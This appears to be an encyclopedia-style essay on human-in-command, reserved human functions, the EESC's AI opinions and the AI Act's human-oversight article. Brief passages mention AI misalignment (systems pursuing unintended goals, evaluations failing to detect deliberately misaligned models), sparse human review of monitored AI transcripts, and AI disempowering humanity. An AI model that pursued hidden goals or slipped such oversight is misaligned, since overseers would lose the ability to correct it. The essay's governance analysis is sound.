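# Human-in-command and proposals to reserve critical societal functions for human decision-makers

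## What does it mean to reserve a function for humans?

Human-in-command is the principle that people should decide whether, when and how to use artificial intelligence (AI) and which tasks to hand to it, and should keep the power to stop it. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the institutions of the European Union, called for this in 2017. Related proposals call for reserved functions, which are particular tasks or powers kept for human decision-makers however well a machine could perform them. Examples include sentencing a defendant and setting an interest rate.

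A more familiar kind of rule lets the machine do the work and requires a person to check it. Governments already use AI to assist decisions on bail, immigration, welfare and child protection, and *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of these decisions as increasingly nominal. How well human checkers perform is an empirical question, but the terms need to be defined first, because people use the same few phrases for quite different arrangements.

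### In the loop, on the loop, in command

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's input helps train the model. The phrase can therefore describe both a pilot and someone labelling photographs.

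Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish human roles by what happens if the person does nothing. They define a human as in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that human's contribution, and as on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the human can prevent, change or override them. If an operator falls asleep, nothing goes through when each decision needs their approval, but everything goes through when they only have a ten-second window to veto it.

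The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a High-Level Expert Group, name human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve oversight. *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the group's definitions. In-the-loop means that humans can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. On-the-loop means that humans can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. In-command means that humans can oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on the economy and society, and decide when and how to use it.

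A person who may veto each decision, but need not approve it, is in the loop by the EU experts' definition and on the loop by Baum and Laux's. The EU experts' looser sense of "in the loop" is more useful for comparing policies. It covers anyone who can intervene in each decision or must approve it, while "on the loop" covers someone who monitors a running system and can step in without approving each decision. The EU's AI Act uses the general term "human oversight" for people's ability to monitor, override and stop a system.

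The "loop" terms describe human oversight of decisions a system is already making, whereas command also covers the choice to have the system at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses another term, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. That comes close to command, although someone could do both without having the power to refuse the system.

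### A benefits agency with a human on every case

A hypothetical agency receives 1,000,000 applications for benefits a year. An AI system reads each application and recommends an outcome, and one of fifty caseworkers signs off on the decision. Each caseworker works 1,600 hours a year and signs off on 20,000 decisions, which leaves 4.8 minutes per decision if they do no other work.

Every decision has a human in the loop, even on Baum and Laux's strict definition, because no payment or refusal goes out without a signature and they count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine". An inspector who counted signatures would find complete coverage. But Baum and Laux add that someone who approves everything without real judgement is not overseeing anything by doing so.

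The signatures don't show who wrote the eligibility rules. Suppose parliament passed a statute that promises help to people in "serious hardship". The system needs a more exact test, so a contractor's engineers picked a threshold, or the software inferred one from ten years of old files. In that case, no official chose the rule that settles most applications.

Human control over a system depends partly on who may withdraw it. A caseworker can reject individual recommendations, but if only the minister can suspend the system, the people who see the doubtful cases cannot halt it, no matter how many they see.

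The minister would have a legal right to switch the system off, but that right would be very hard to use because the agency has too few caseworkers to do the work without it. If assessing an application from scratch takes an hour, the full caseload of one million needs 625 caseworkers. The agency has 50, who could decide 80,000 applications in the year while the other 920,000 applicants waited.

### Authority on paper and authority in fact

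Formal delegation is an open transfer of the authority to decide, by law, contract or appointment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in its definition. The agency has not formally delegated its decisions, since its caseworkers still hold the power to make them. It may have delegated them de facto, which means that a human holds the authority on paper but a system determines the outcome in practice.

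Economists described this gap between humans long before anyone worried about it with machines. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a principal can always overrule a subordinate who proposes projects. She learns enough to judge the projects with probability E, and learning costs her effort. He learns enough with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If she is uninformed and he is informed, she accepts his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. Her expected payoff is

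E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − (her cost of becoming informed).

The middle term is the rubber stamp. With probability (1 − E)·e the subordinate has real authority and no formal authority.

Suppose the caseworker is the principal and the AI is the subordinate. If 4.8 minutes is enough to form an independent view in one case out of twenty, and the system always has an informed recommendation, then E is 0.05, e is 1, and the recommendation settles 950,000 applications a year. This can happen even if no caseworker is lazy, because an uninformed principal does best to accept the proposal as long as α is above zero. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate. Their model fits software imperfectly, since their subordinate cares about his career and perks, but *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. A system that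 proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use a tool that sorted people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement does not prove that officers deferred to the tool, since good officers and a good tool would also agree often. The EDPS recommends that where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume automation and treat the system as though it were running on its own, which avoids the need to prove deference.

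### Four layers of authority

People can keep authority to set a function's goals and rules, decide cases, review cases, and take the function back. They can hold any one of these powers while losing another.

Setting goals and rules includes writing the statute and choosing the threshold that determines whether a case counts as "serious hardship". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) treats the power to define a system's goals as a component of human agency distinct from final authority over crucial choices. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) makes a related argument that human-in-the-loop thinking neglects the role of society as a whole because it encourages the belief that an expert inside the system solves the problem of regulation.

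Engin and colleagues argue that human authority over the rules is not enough to make a decision human in cases that no rule-writer could have specified in advance. Their argument is persuasive in the case of an applicant whose hardship fits no box on the form, but it has much less force where the only issue is whether last month's income was below a published limit.

Deciding a case means forming the judgement that settles it, while reviewing a case means checking a judgement that someone or something else has prepared. The agency's caseworkers formally decide, but with 4.8 minutes they can at best review. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes some measures that would make their review more than a formality: a maximum workload per shift, independent checks by more than one person on high-stakes decisions, and periodic tests of how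 operators decide without the system. It also includes a "stop-the-line" power that lets operators halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. This power goes beyond reviewing cases, and the invented agency's caseworkers lack it.

AI companies reverse the agency's arrangement, in which a human is on every case but perhaps nobody is in charge of the rules. The companies keep humans at the top and very few on the individual pieces of work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) distinguishes between doing research work, reviewing it, setting direction and authorising consequential steps such as releasing a model. At Anthropic, one of these companies, AI writes more than 90% of the code that enters the codebase. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Humans still set the higher-level directions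 and make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

Taking the function back requires a legal right and a working alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The hypothetical agency has the right to decide but no replacement system. Engin and colleagues add that a benefits system embedded in public infrastructure narrows what later governments can practically do, so people who never agreed to it may be unable to reverse it.

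Human-in-the-loop rules concern who decides and reviews individual cases. Human-in-command mainly requires that humans set the goals and rules and can take the function back. A law can reserve any of these powers for humans. For example, it might require a caseworker to make every decision to refuse benefits, or it might let software refuse claims and reserve only the setting of eligibility thresholds for parliament.

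### Two reasons for reserving a function

People defend reservations on two grounds that are easy to confuse. One is that the machine may do the job badly, either because it makes mistakes or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Pistillo and colleagues base their case on this risk, noting that AI companies cannot guarantee that their systems are aligned and that standard evaluations have recently failed to tell production models from deliberately misaligned ones. Misalignment also weakens the case for rubber-stamping, because Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project always has some value for the principal. If a recommendation could be worse than no decision, signing it unread is no longer the sensible default.

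This reason for reserving a function depends on evidence, so it can weaken as AI systems improve, and it is already weak where humans perform worse. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) notes that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail cases and that AI systems can make better diagnoses than many doctors. It also lists harms to dignity among the problems delegation can cause, and greater accuracy would not obviously fix those.

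The other ground for reserving a function is that humans should hold the authority even if a machine would do better. Engin and colleagues defend a "non-delegable core" of governing decisions on this basis. They argue that legitimate authority needs someone who bears responsibility and whom others can sanction, remove or overrule. People can log an algorithm's outputs and inspect its logic, but the algorithm cannot bear responsibility. Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues distinguish their position from his. They take no view on whether machines decide less well, and they concede that a well-designed algorithm can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest.

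The concession can lead to more mistakes. Suppose the agency's AI alone gets 2% of applications wrong and unaided caseworkers get 5% wrong. Reserving the decisions for caseworkers then produces 30,000 extra mistakes a year. Anyone concerned only with error should let the AI decide. Those who think humans should hold the authority regardless have to explain what wrongly refused applicants get in return, and some of those applicants will find "a person who must answer for the refusal" inadequate.

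What it means to reserve a function for humans depends largely on whether a human must be responsible for each decision or only for the system that makes them. A minister who approved the system and can lose office over it is also a human who is accountable for its decisions. Engin and colleagues think this is insufficient for their core decisions, and want a human involved in making each one. One of their examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme of automated debt notices from which officials progressively removed human review. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The episode is good evidence that responsibility becomes unclear when nobody decides individual cases, but weaker evidence that a clearly named minister could not have been held responsible.

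Requiring a human signature achieves little if the person signs in a hurry, because they will catch few errors and exercise hardly any judgement that they could answer for.

### Which functions are critical?

In this debate, a function is critical if many people depend on it without an easy alternative and its failure or capture would do serious harm that is hard to undo. Examples include payments, credit and monetary policy in the economy; making law, judging cases and using force in politics; and electricity, water, communications and hospitals in infrastructure. A function reserved for humans can still use software. An electricity grid, for example, needs automatic controls that act faster than any operator, but people can decide whose supply to cut in a shortage.

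There is no agreed list of functions to reserve for humans. Engin and colleagues offer four criteria for decisions that must stay human: fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, and moral judgement in context that nobody can fully specify in advance. They leave others to draw the exact boundary in fields such as welfare and immigration. They also recognise that decisions can matter together even when no single one does. In ranking online content, for example, millions of small choices shape what the public can know. For such functions they recommend continuously monitoring and correcting the overall pattern, since a human reviewing each choice would not see it. Liu and Xu instead sort decisions by risk: full machine autonomy for routine work, human supervision for moderate risks, and human final decisions where the stakes are high. Benefits claims are hard to sort this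 way, because a late payment that the agency considers a routine error can cause a family to lose its home.

The meanings of the terms used for this goal are also disputed. "Meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, has been central to United Nations discussions of such weapons since 2014, but Liu and Xu report that it still has no universally accepted definition. "Human-in-command" is also used in different ways. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes it as humans having the final say over a system, which is narrower than deciding whether to have the system at all. Two governments could both promise human command over benefits, with one meaning that a person signs every letter and the other that a minister can cancel the contract for the system.

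## What did the European Economic and Social Committee ask for?

The EESC cannot make law. Its members come from employers' organisations, trade unions and other civil society groups. They assist the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission "in an advisory capacity", according to the treaty provision quoted on the EESC's *About* (2010) page. Lawmakers have to request the Committee's opinion on some proposals, but they can ignore it. The Committee also writes opinions on its own initiative. The Commission replies in writing, but it doesn't have to change anything. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission's reply to a 2026 opinion on digital rules, opens by welcoming the Committee's support for the Commission's own aims.

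### The opinion of 31 May 2017

The EESC called for human command in an own-initiative opinion, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the Workers' Group, was responsible for drafting it as rapporteur. On the day of the vote, Robohub's *Livestream* (2017) predicted conflicting views in the plenary, especially on legal personality for robots. The opinion passed with 159 votes for, 3 against and 14 abstentions, according to *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), its Polish edition in the EU's Official Journal.

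In paragraph 1.6, the Committee recommended a human-in-command approach, with responsible, safe and useful development of AI, in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". (The English wording is from a later EESC position paper (2019).) "At all times" rules out a system that nobody can interrupt, but the formula doesn't reserve any particular task for humans. A tax authority that can switch off its assessment software whenever it likes arguably retains control, even if the software settles every tax bill.

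The Committee applied its principle that "machines remain machines" most concretely to liability, in paragraph 3.33. The European Parliament had suggested exploring an "e-personality" for robots, which would make a robot liable for the damage it caused. The Committee opposed every form of legal personality for AI. It argued that liability law prevents harm because manufacturers expect to pay for it, and that this effect could disappear once they can shift the risk onto the machine. It also rejected the comparison with limited companies, arguing that a natural person is always ultimately responsible for those. That reply is weak, since limited liability exists so that shareholders don't owe a company's unpaid debts, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on it.

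The Committee came closest to a general call for reserved functions in paragraph 3.12, in a passage about transparency. It asked for AI systems that people can understand, monitor and explain after the fact, and said it was also necessary to settle which decisions may be left to AI and which may not, and when human intervention should be desirable or mandatory. This goes further than human control at all times, because some decisions would stay with people even if the machine were perfectly controllable.

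Yet the Committee did very little with the idea. It left the sentence out of the fourteen conclusions at the front of the opinion and didn't say who should settle the question, although it wanted policymakers, AI and safety specialists, businesses and civil society organisations to write the safety requirements together. Two paragraphs before the sentence, it mentioned policing, mortgage applications and insurance as areas where AI already affected people's lives, but it didn't say that decisions in any of them should be reserved for humans. It was more definite about weapons, backing the call by Human Rights Watch and others for a ban on autonomous systems.

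The Committee also used "human-in-command" in a much narrower sense, to explain what it meant by a worker's "autonomy and control". In paragraph 3.25, where the phrase appears in brackets, it favoured systems in which person and machine strengthen each other. It wanted workers to help develop these systems so that workers keep enough autonomy and control, and some pleasure in the job. It used the phrase the same way in paragraph 3.27, where it called for everyone to be taught from an early age to work with AI.

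Humanity can keep control over machines without employees having a say over their own tasks, and the reverse is also possible. A parliament might vote, after a full debate, for software that leaves caseworkers nothing to decide. A hospital might give its radiologists plenty of freedom in how they use a diagnostic system that the public never agreed to.

The Committee also addressed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It cited Stephen Hawking's view that general AI would mean the end of humanity, and mentioned experts who want a kill switch or a reset button. In response, it recommended human-in-command again in paragraph 3.42, in almost the same words. It added that the discussion of superintelligence, though important, was overshadowing the debate about the effects of AI already in use.

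This doesn't really answer Hawking. He worried, as the Committee reported, that AI would develop at a pace people could no longer follow, so whether people could retain control was the point in dispute. The Committee did ask policymakers, industry, employers, unions and researchers to watch for "game-changers", such as a leap in ability that might signal general AI or heavy job losses with no new jobs in prospect, and to respond with policy or law. It set no threshold for either kind of change.

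### Muller's wider version

The broad definition of human-in-command, in which people decide whether to use AI at all, comes more from Muller than from the formula the plenary adopted. In the EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, she repeated the line about machines remaining machines, but said human command also covers "if, when and how AI is used" and which tasks to hand over. She argued that it was up to us to decide whether we want AI to do certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions.

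Her reading has some support in the opinion. Besides the sentence in paragraph 3.12, the Committee wrote in paragraph 3.24 that technology does not take control of us, and that governments, employers and unions should consider which tasks people want to keep doing themselves. But these remarks are in the body of the text, and the recommendation itself is about keeping control of machines. A government could follow the recommendation alone without considering whether to have the system.

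In the hypothetical benefits agency from the previous section, each of the fifty caseworkers can reject any recommendation, so the agency could claim that people retain control at all times. Muller's version also requires that somebody chose to let AI assess hardship and can still choose otherwise. She didn't specify who, and the "we" in her statement could mean parliament, the agency, its staff or the applicants. These groups may well disagree with each other.

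If parliament tried to apply paragraph 3.12, it would find no list of functions to start from and no test for whether a person should decide a hardship claim. If the agency then ignored parliament's answer, the opinion provides for no regulator or court to stop it. A list, a test and a means of enforcement may be a lot to expect from nine pages on all of AI, written by a body that can't legislate. A list drawn up in 2017 might also have aged badly. But without at least a test, nobody could tell whether a government had followed the principle.

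### A test, and then a request for law

A year later, Muller wanted EU texts to include two legal ideas, according to Solal (2018) in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*. The first was that the level of risk should determine who decides, with humans taking high-risk decisions, possibly with a machine's help. The second was that a machine could take other decisions only if a human could explain its reasons, which required a human to be "in command".

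The risk rule is an improvement because a regulator could apply it once someone had defined "high risk". But if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the human, the rule leaves the less accurate decision-maker in charge of the decisions where mistakes do the most damage.

The requirement to explain the machine's reasons gives people much less command over the system than Muller described in 2017, because an official could explain a decision well without having had a say in whether to use the system.

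In 2021 the Committee gave its opinion on the Commission's proposed AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and imposes requirements on others. Muller was rapporteur again, and the plenary adopted her opinion on 22 September by 225 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The central request was that the Act provide for "certain decisions to remain the prerogative of humans", which the EESC's official English summary, *Regulation on artificial intelligence*, presents as an application of human-in-command.

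The full text, available in German as the EESC's *KI-Verordnung* (2021), names eight fields where it is particularly important that humans make certain decisions: justice, law enforcement, social services, health care, housing, financial services, labour relations and education. The Committee singled out these fields because decisions in them have an ethical dimension and legal or societal effects.

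The Committee also separated two questions that the draft Act treated as one: whether the requirements for risky systems would really protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether we want AI to take over most decision-making, even in critical areas such as law enforcement and the courts. Better technology could answer the first question but not the second. The Committee objected that the draft assumed AI can largely replace human decisions once it meets the requirements.

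This is a good objection, and the Committee's clearest argument for reserving functions for people as well as supervising machines. The request itself is harder to apply, because the eight fields are only examples and each covers many different decisions. "Financial services" includes both refusing a mortgage and blocking a suspicious card payment within a second, and the Committee presumably didn't want a person to do both. Its criterion might separate them, since it requires an ethical dimension as well as legal or societal effects, but the result would depend heavily on who judges which decisions have that dimension. Blocking a card payment arguably has one if the customer is trying to buy food.

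The Committee did not explain at any length why an ethical dimension calls for a human. In the EESC's press release, *AI in Europe*, Muller's explanation was that "not all decisions can be reduced to ones and zeros". That is more a slogan than an argument, because a decision can be expressed as a number and still involve moral judgment, as when a judge sets a prison sentence in months.

The opinion has a better argument about courts in paragraph 4.21. The Committee maintained that reaching a judgment goes far beyond evaluating existing data, which was mostly what AI systems did in 2021. This argument may not hold for later systems. In the same paragraph, the Committee regretted that the draft did not cover AI in democratic processes such as elections.

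Some of the Committee's other requests would have made human authority easier to exercise. It wanted workers who oversee AI to receive specific training and protection from demotion or dismissal if they disregard the system's output. The benefits agency's caseworkers would need this protection, but with 4.8 minutes per decision they would also need more time, which the Committee did not request.

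The Committee wanted independent third parties to assess every high-risk system, and a complaints procedure for people harmed by AI. Neither proposal quite provides the missing enforcer, a body to ensure that reserved decisions stay with humans. Assessing whether a system meets its technical requirements does not settle whether a machine should be doing the job. The Committee did warn of a related danger, that the Act's list of high-risk uses could make contested uses look legitimate.

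When EU lawmakers reached a provisional agreement on the Act, a statement in the EESC's *AI Act* welcomed the inclusion of several recommendations from 2021. One example it gave was the ban on rating people's trustworthiness by their behaviour or personal characteristics, known as social scoring. Article 14 of the Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### Both sides claim the phrase

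In January 2025 the Committee split over whether AI at work needed new legislation, and only the side opposed to it appealed to human-in-command by name. The majority, whose opinion is summarised in the EESC's *Pro-worker AI*, called for legal changes to ensure that "humans remain in control in all human-machine interactions". They also wanted a dedicated EU legal instrument requiring employers to discuss AI deployment with workers.

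Members of the Employers' Group tabled a counter-opinion, reproduced in the EESC's *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2025). They agreed that AI "must always follow the human in command principle", but argued that EU law on AI already followed it, so enforcing existing rules would be enough. Isabel Yglesias, who presented their case, cited 116 legislative instruments covering AI. The counter-opinion gives 116 as the total for the EU's whole digital agenda, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the law protects people from automated decisions at work. Sophia Reisecker, speaking for the other side, complained that the employers had no concrete solutions to workers' concerns.

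The counter-opinion lost by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions. The EESC reported that the majority's text then passed by 142 to 103, with 14 abstentions. Both sides could invoke human command in good faith because the Committee had never specified what would violate it.

The EESC's work in 2026 has been more about getting AI into use. In January its plenary approved an opinion on the Commission's Apply AI Strategy by 212 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. The EESC (2026) welcomed the strategy as a "timely and ambitious initiative to accelerate the responsible uptake" of AI. The debate, recorded in the EESC's *Apply AI Strategy* (2026), covered competitiveness, computing capacity, skills and public trust. Lucilla Sioli of the Commission promoted an "AI-first policy mindset", while Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS reaffirmed an approach in which AI empowers people rather than replacing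 them. Nobody is on record as proposing a list of decisions to keep for humans.

In March, the Committee gave its opinion on the Commission's plan to simplify digital law, including the AI Act. The key points of that opinion, *Digital Omnibus*, concern definitions, reporting and deadlines, and do not repeat the Committee's 2021 request. For instance, the Committee recommended that the obligations for high-risk AI apply only when the relevant technical standards are ready.

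At the same plenary session, the EESC (2026) adopted an opinion on working conditions that made the benefits of AI conditional on respect for "the principle of human control". The committee wanted workers to be able to understand and challenge decisions about their careers. Such a right would help someone whom software has passed over for promotion, but it applies only after the decision and leaves open whether software should have made it.

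The Committee's latest warnings concern industrial policy, but they are also relevant to command in Muller's wider sense. In September the EESC (2026) argued that the EU's plan to expand cloud and AI capacity could leave Europe more dependent on foreign technology companies, and that it gave affected communities too little say. That dependence could make it hard to withdraw, for example, a benefits system that runs on a foreign company's models and data centres.

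## How did human-in-command become human oversight in EU law?

The European Commission adopted the phrase "human-in-command" in 2019, left it out of its list of oversight methods in 2020, and in 2021 proposed a law that required human oversight instead. The change of label matters less than the changes in who decides, what they decide about, and what their decisions are meant to protect.

### The expert group's two versions

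The phrase came into Commission policy through the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), 52 people the Commission appointed in 2018 to write ethics guidelines. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, recounts the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. More than 500 commenters responded to the first draft, and both they and the experts were divided over whether to discuss artificial general intelligence at all.

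The human oversight requirement in that first draft, the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), doesn't mention human-in-command. The experts asked for more or earlier human intervention where a system has a greater impact on society. They also wanted people who use AI at work to be allowed to deviate from its recommendations.

In their remarks on autonomy, the experts went well beyond oversight. They thought people should have a right to decide whether to be subject to AI decision-making, and a right to opt out or withdraw. A footnote added a right to "individually and collectively decide" how AI systems operate at work. These rights let the people affected by a system make some of the decisions about it, so that they are not subordinate to it. But an applicant who opts out of automated assessment decides only how her own claim is handled, and the software still assesses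 other applicants.

The draft lists several uses of AI that raise concern, including citizen scoring and autonomous weapons, but states that the group's members did not agree on how concerning they were. The members therefore probably could not have agreed on a list of functions to reserve for humans.

The experts added human-in-command in the final Guidelines of April 2019. The Commission endorsed the Guidelines the same day, and its *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) repeats their definition of human-in-command in a footnote. The definition covers oversight of a system's wider effects and the power to choose when and how to use the system "in any particular situation". This can include not using AI in a particular situation, setting how much discretion people keep while using it, and making sure they can override its decisions.

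Muller, the EESC's rapporteur, had spoken of deciding "if, when and how" to use AI. The 2019 definition keeps the "if" only as the option not to use the system in a given situation. Its examples are mostly about running a system that somebody has already decided to have, though "situation" could be read broadly enough to include assessing hardship claims across a whole country.

Human-in-command had also become optional. The EESC had recommended it as the general approach to AI, but the Commission wrote that an organisation may achieve oversight through an in-the-loop, on-the-loop or in-command approach. A company could therefore choose to monitor its system without ever considering whether the system should exist.

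The definition doesn't identify the human in command. Smuha explains that the Guidelines were for "AI practitioners", meaning those who develop, deploy or use AI in their work, while the experts addressed governments in separate recommendations. The definition is therefore most naturally read as meaning that a hospital commands its diagnostic system and a bank commands its credit model. The Commission still gave oversight a broad purpose, which was to help ensure that AI does not undermine human autonomy "or causes other adverse effects". The Commission itself pointed out that none of this was binding.

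### A refusal that only a human may make

In its 2020 White Paper, which set out options for legislation, the European Commission proposed making human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI. An application would generally count as high-risk if both the sector and the particular use involved significant risks. For example, healthcare might well be a high-risk sector, but using software to schedule hospital appointments would not normally involve significant risks.

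The Commission described four forms that oversight could take. A person might have to review and validate an output before it takes effect, or be available to review it afterwards. A person might monitor a running system and be able to switch it off. Designers might also build in limits, so that a driverless car stops when poor visibility impairs its sensors. The list was not exhaustive, but it did not include command over a system's use and its wider effects on society.

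In the Commission's example of the first form, a decision to refuse someone benefits "may be taken by a human only", which sounds like a reserved function. But the Commission would let an AI system refuse someone a credit card, as long as a human could review the refusal later. Deciding which decisions people should make themselves is the kind of judgment the EESC had asked for in 2017.

The example is stricter than the rule it illustrates, which requires only that a human has "reviewed and validated" the output. The hypothetical benefits agency would comply because a caseworker signs every refusal, however hurriedly. If the Commission meant for a human to form the judgment, it needed a different rule.

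A year later the Commission stated the stronger idea more plainly, though again not in legislation. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace it to the 2021 review of the Commission's Coordinated Plan on AI. The review said that AI should never be a stand-alone decision-maker in law enforcement, migration or asylum. AI could supply leads for an investigation or an assessment of a case, but a human should always make the final decision. Doctors should likewise have the final say on whether and how to treat a patient.

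### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 in *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021). Article 14 of the proposal covered human oversight. Paragraph 4(d), as quoted in *Comprehensive Human Oversight Translational model* (2021), would let an overseer choose "in any particular situation" not to use the system or to override its output.

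The paragraph in the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is almost identical. The phrase "in any particular situation" also appears in the 2019 definition of human-in-command, and all three texts include the power to override. Part of the experts' idea therefore became binding law nearly word for word.

It is much clearer than in 2019 who holds the power, because Article 14 gives it to "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". The provider, the company that supplies the system, must design the system so that these people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It does this by building in the necessary measures or identifying measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and watch for automation bias,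 the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They must also be able to stop the system safely.

A caseworker with this role at the benefits agency could set aside any recommendation. Article 14 might also improve on the agency's arrangements, under which only the minister can suspend the system, because the Act requires overseers to have a stop button or something similar. Whether caseworkers gain these powers depends on whom the agency appoints. It could assign oversight to one supervisor and leave the fifty caseworkers as they were. Either way, an overseer's role does not include deciding whether software should assess "serious hardship" at all.

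A worker who is able to reject a recommendation may still not be free to do so. The 2018 draft would have *allowed* workers to deviate from the system. Article 14 is about how the provider supplies the system, so a caseworker may have a working override button and a manager who objects whenever she presses it. Constantino (2022), in *Exploring article 14 of the EU AI proposal*, criticised the proposal for putting little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. Article 26 of the final Act helps somewhat by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, find that the Act lacks provisions on oversight at the level of the organisation.

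The purpose of oversight also changed. Under Article 14(2), its aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the Guidelines and the White Paper had linked oversight to human autonomy, whereas the Act doesn't explicitly make autonomy the aim of oversight. Recital 27 does refer to the 2019 Guidelines and mention respect for "personal autonomy", but recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, can't impose duties by themselves.

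This change could matter a great deal as AI improves. Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a safer system may need less oversight, but better performance doesn't weaken a claim to self-government. Someone who makes that claim can still try to bring it under "fundamental rights", which in EU law include human dignity and a fair hearing. That argument is plausible for a criminal trial, where the defendant can say that the right to a fair hearing is a right to be heard by a person, but it is harder to make about setting the threshold for hardship payments.

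Griesel and Matschak note that organisations often buy these systems because autonomous decisions save money, and that it is unclear how intensive human supervision fits with that. The word "proportionate" allows a deployer to argue that close attention to every case would defeat the point of the system, and it could well be right about the economics.

Article 14 sets one stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the closest the article comes to requiring human judgment before action. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. In 2021 the Commission had insisted that a human should always make the final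 decision in these fields. A waiver doesn't formally contradict that position, because it removes only the requirement for two separate confirmations, but it weakens the check where a mistaken match could lead to someone's detention.

The July 2026 amendments did not change the AI Act's wording on human oversight. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records eleven changes to the Act, and the Commission's consolidated text marks none of them in Article 14. Lawmakers did postpone the date from which the article's duties apply.

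### Has the law diluted the principle?

People who think EU law has weakened human-in-command can point out that no article of the AI Act requires anyone to ask whether a society should delegate a given function to AI. In 2021, the EESC had asked lawmakers to reserve certain decisions for humans, in fields from justice to housing. Lawmakers adopted a duty of human oversight but no general rule of that kind.

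Such a rule fits awkwardly with the Act's legal character. Under Recital 1, the Act's purpose is to improve the functioning of the internal market, with a uniform legal framework for AI (SpringLex, 2024). The 2021 version of the recital also describes the free movement of AI goods and services as "preventing Member States from imposing restrictions" on them (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2021)206*). The final version keeps this aim but exempts restrictions that the Act expressly authorises.

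That could cause trouble for a national parliament that wanted to forbid private banks from letting AI refuse mortgages. The banks' suppliers could argue that the parliament had restricted a product that EU law allows. This argument is much weaker against a government that declines to use AI in its own offices, since the Act doesn't oblige agencies to buy AI systems. Under Recital 63, a system's high-risk status does not make its use lawful under other EU or national laws, which partly answers the EESC's worry that the high-risk list would make contested uses look legitimate.

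*The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* identifies a related gap for public administration. The Act contains many provisions for public authorities but no chapter dedicated to them, and it does not directly address what legal basis an authority needs before it automates its decisions. For the benefits agency, the question is whether parliament must approve the system or the minister can simply sign a contract. The agency could satisfy every paragraph of Article 14 without having shown that anyone had authority to automate. Leaving the question to national law may still be defensible, because member states organise their administrations differently.

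The duty of oversight also depends on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which does not always match the importance of the function. The list does not include setting a central bank's interest rate. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* also excludes software that only recognises and tallies ballots, which it treats as a technical aid. However, a voter-advice app that matches people with parties is high-risk because it may sway their choice. The Commission's reading follows the Act's text, which covers systems *intended* to influence an election or how people vote. But an error in the count could change who governs, so an account of critical functions would surely include vote counting.

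One argument against the charge of dilution is that Article 5 bans some uses of AI outright. Each ban is a collective decision not to use AI for a particular purpose. Lawmakers extended the list from eight bans to ten in 2026. As adopted in 2024, the Act also required the Commission to consider every year whether the list needed amending, so the question of whether to use AI would at least come up regularly.

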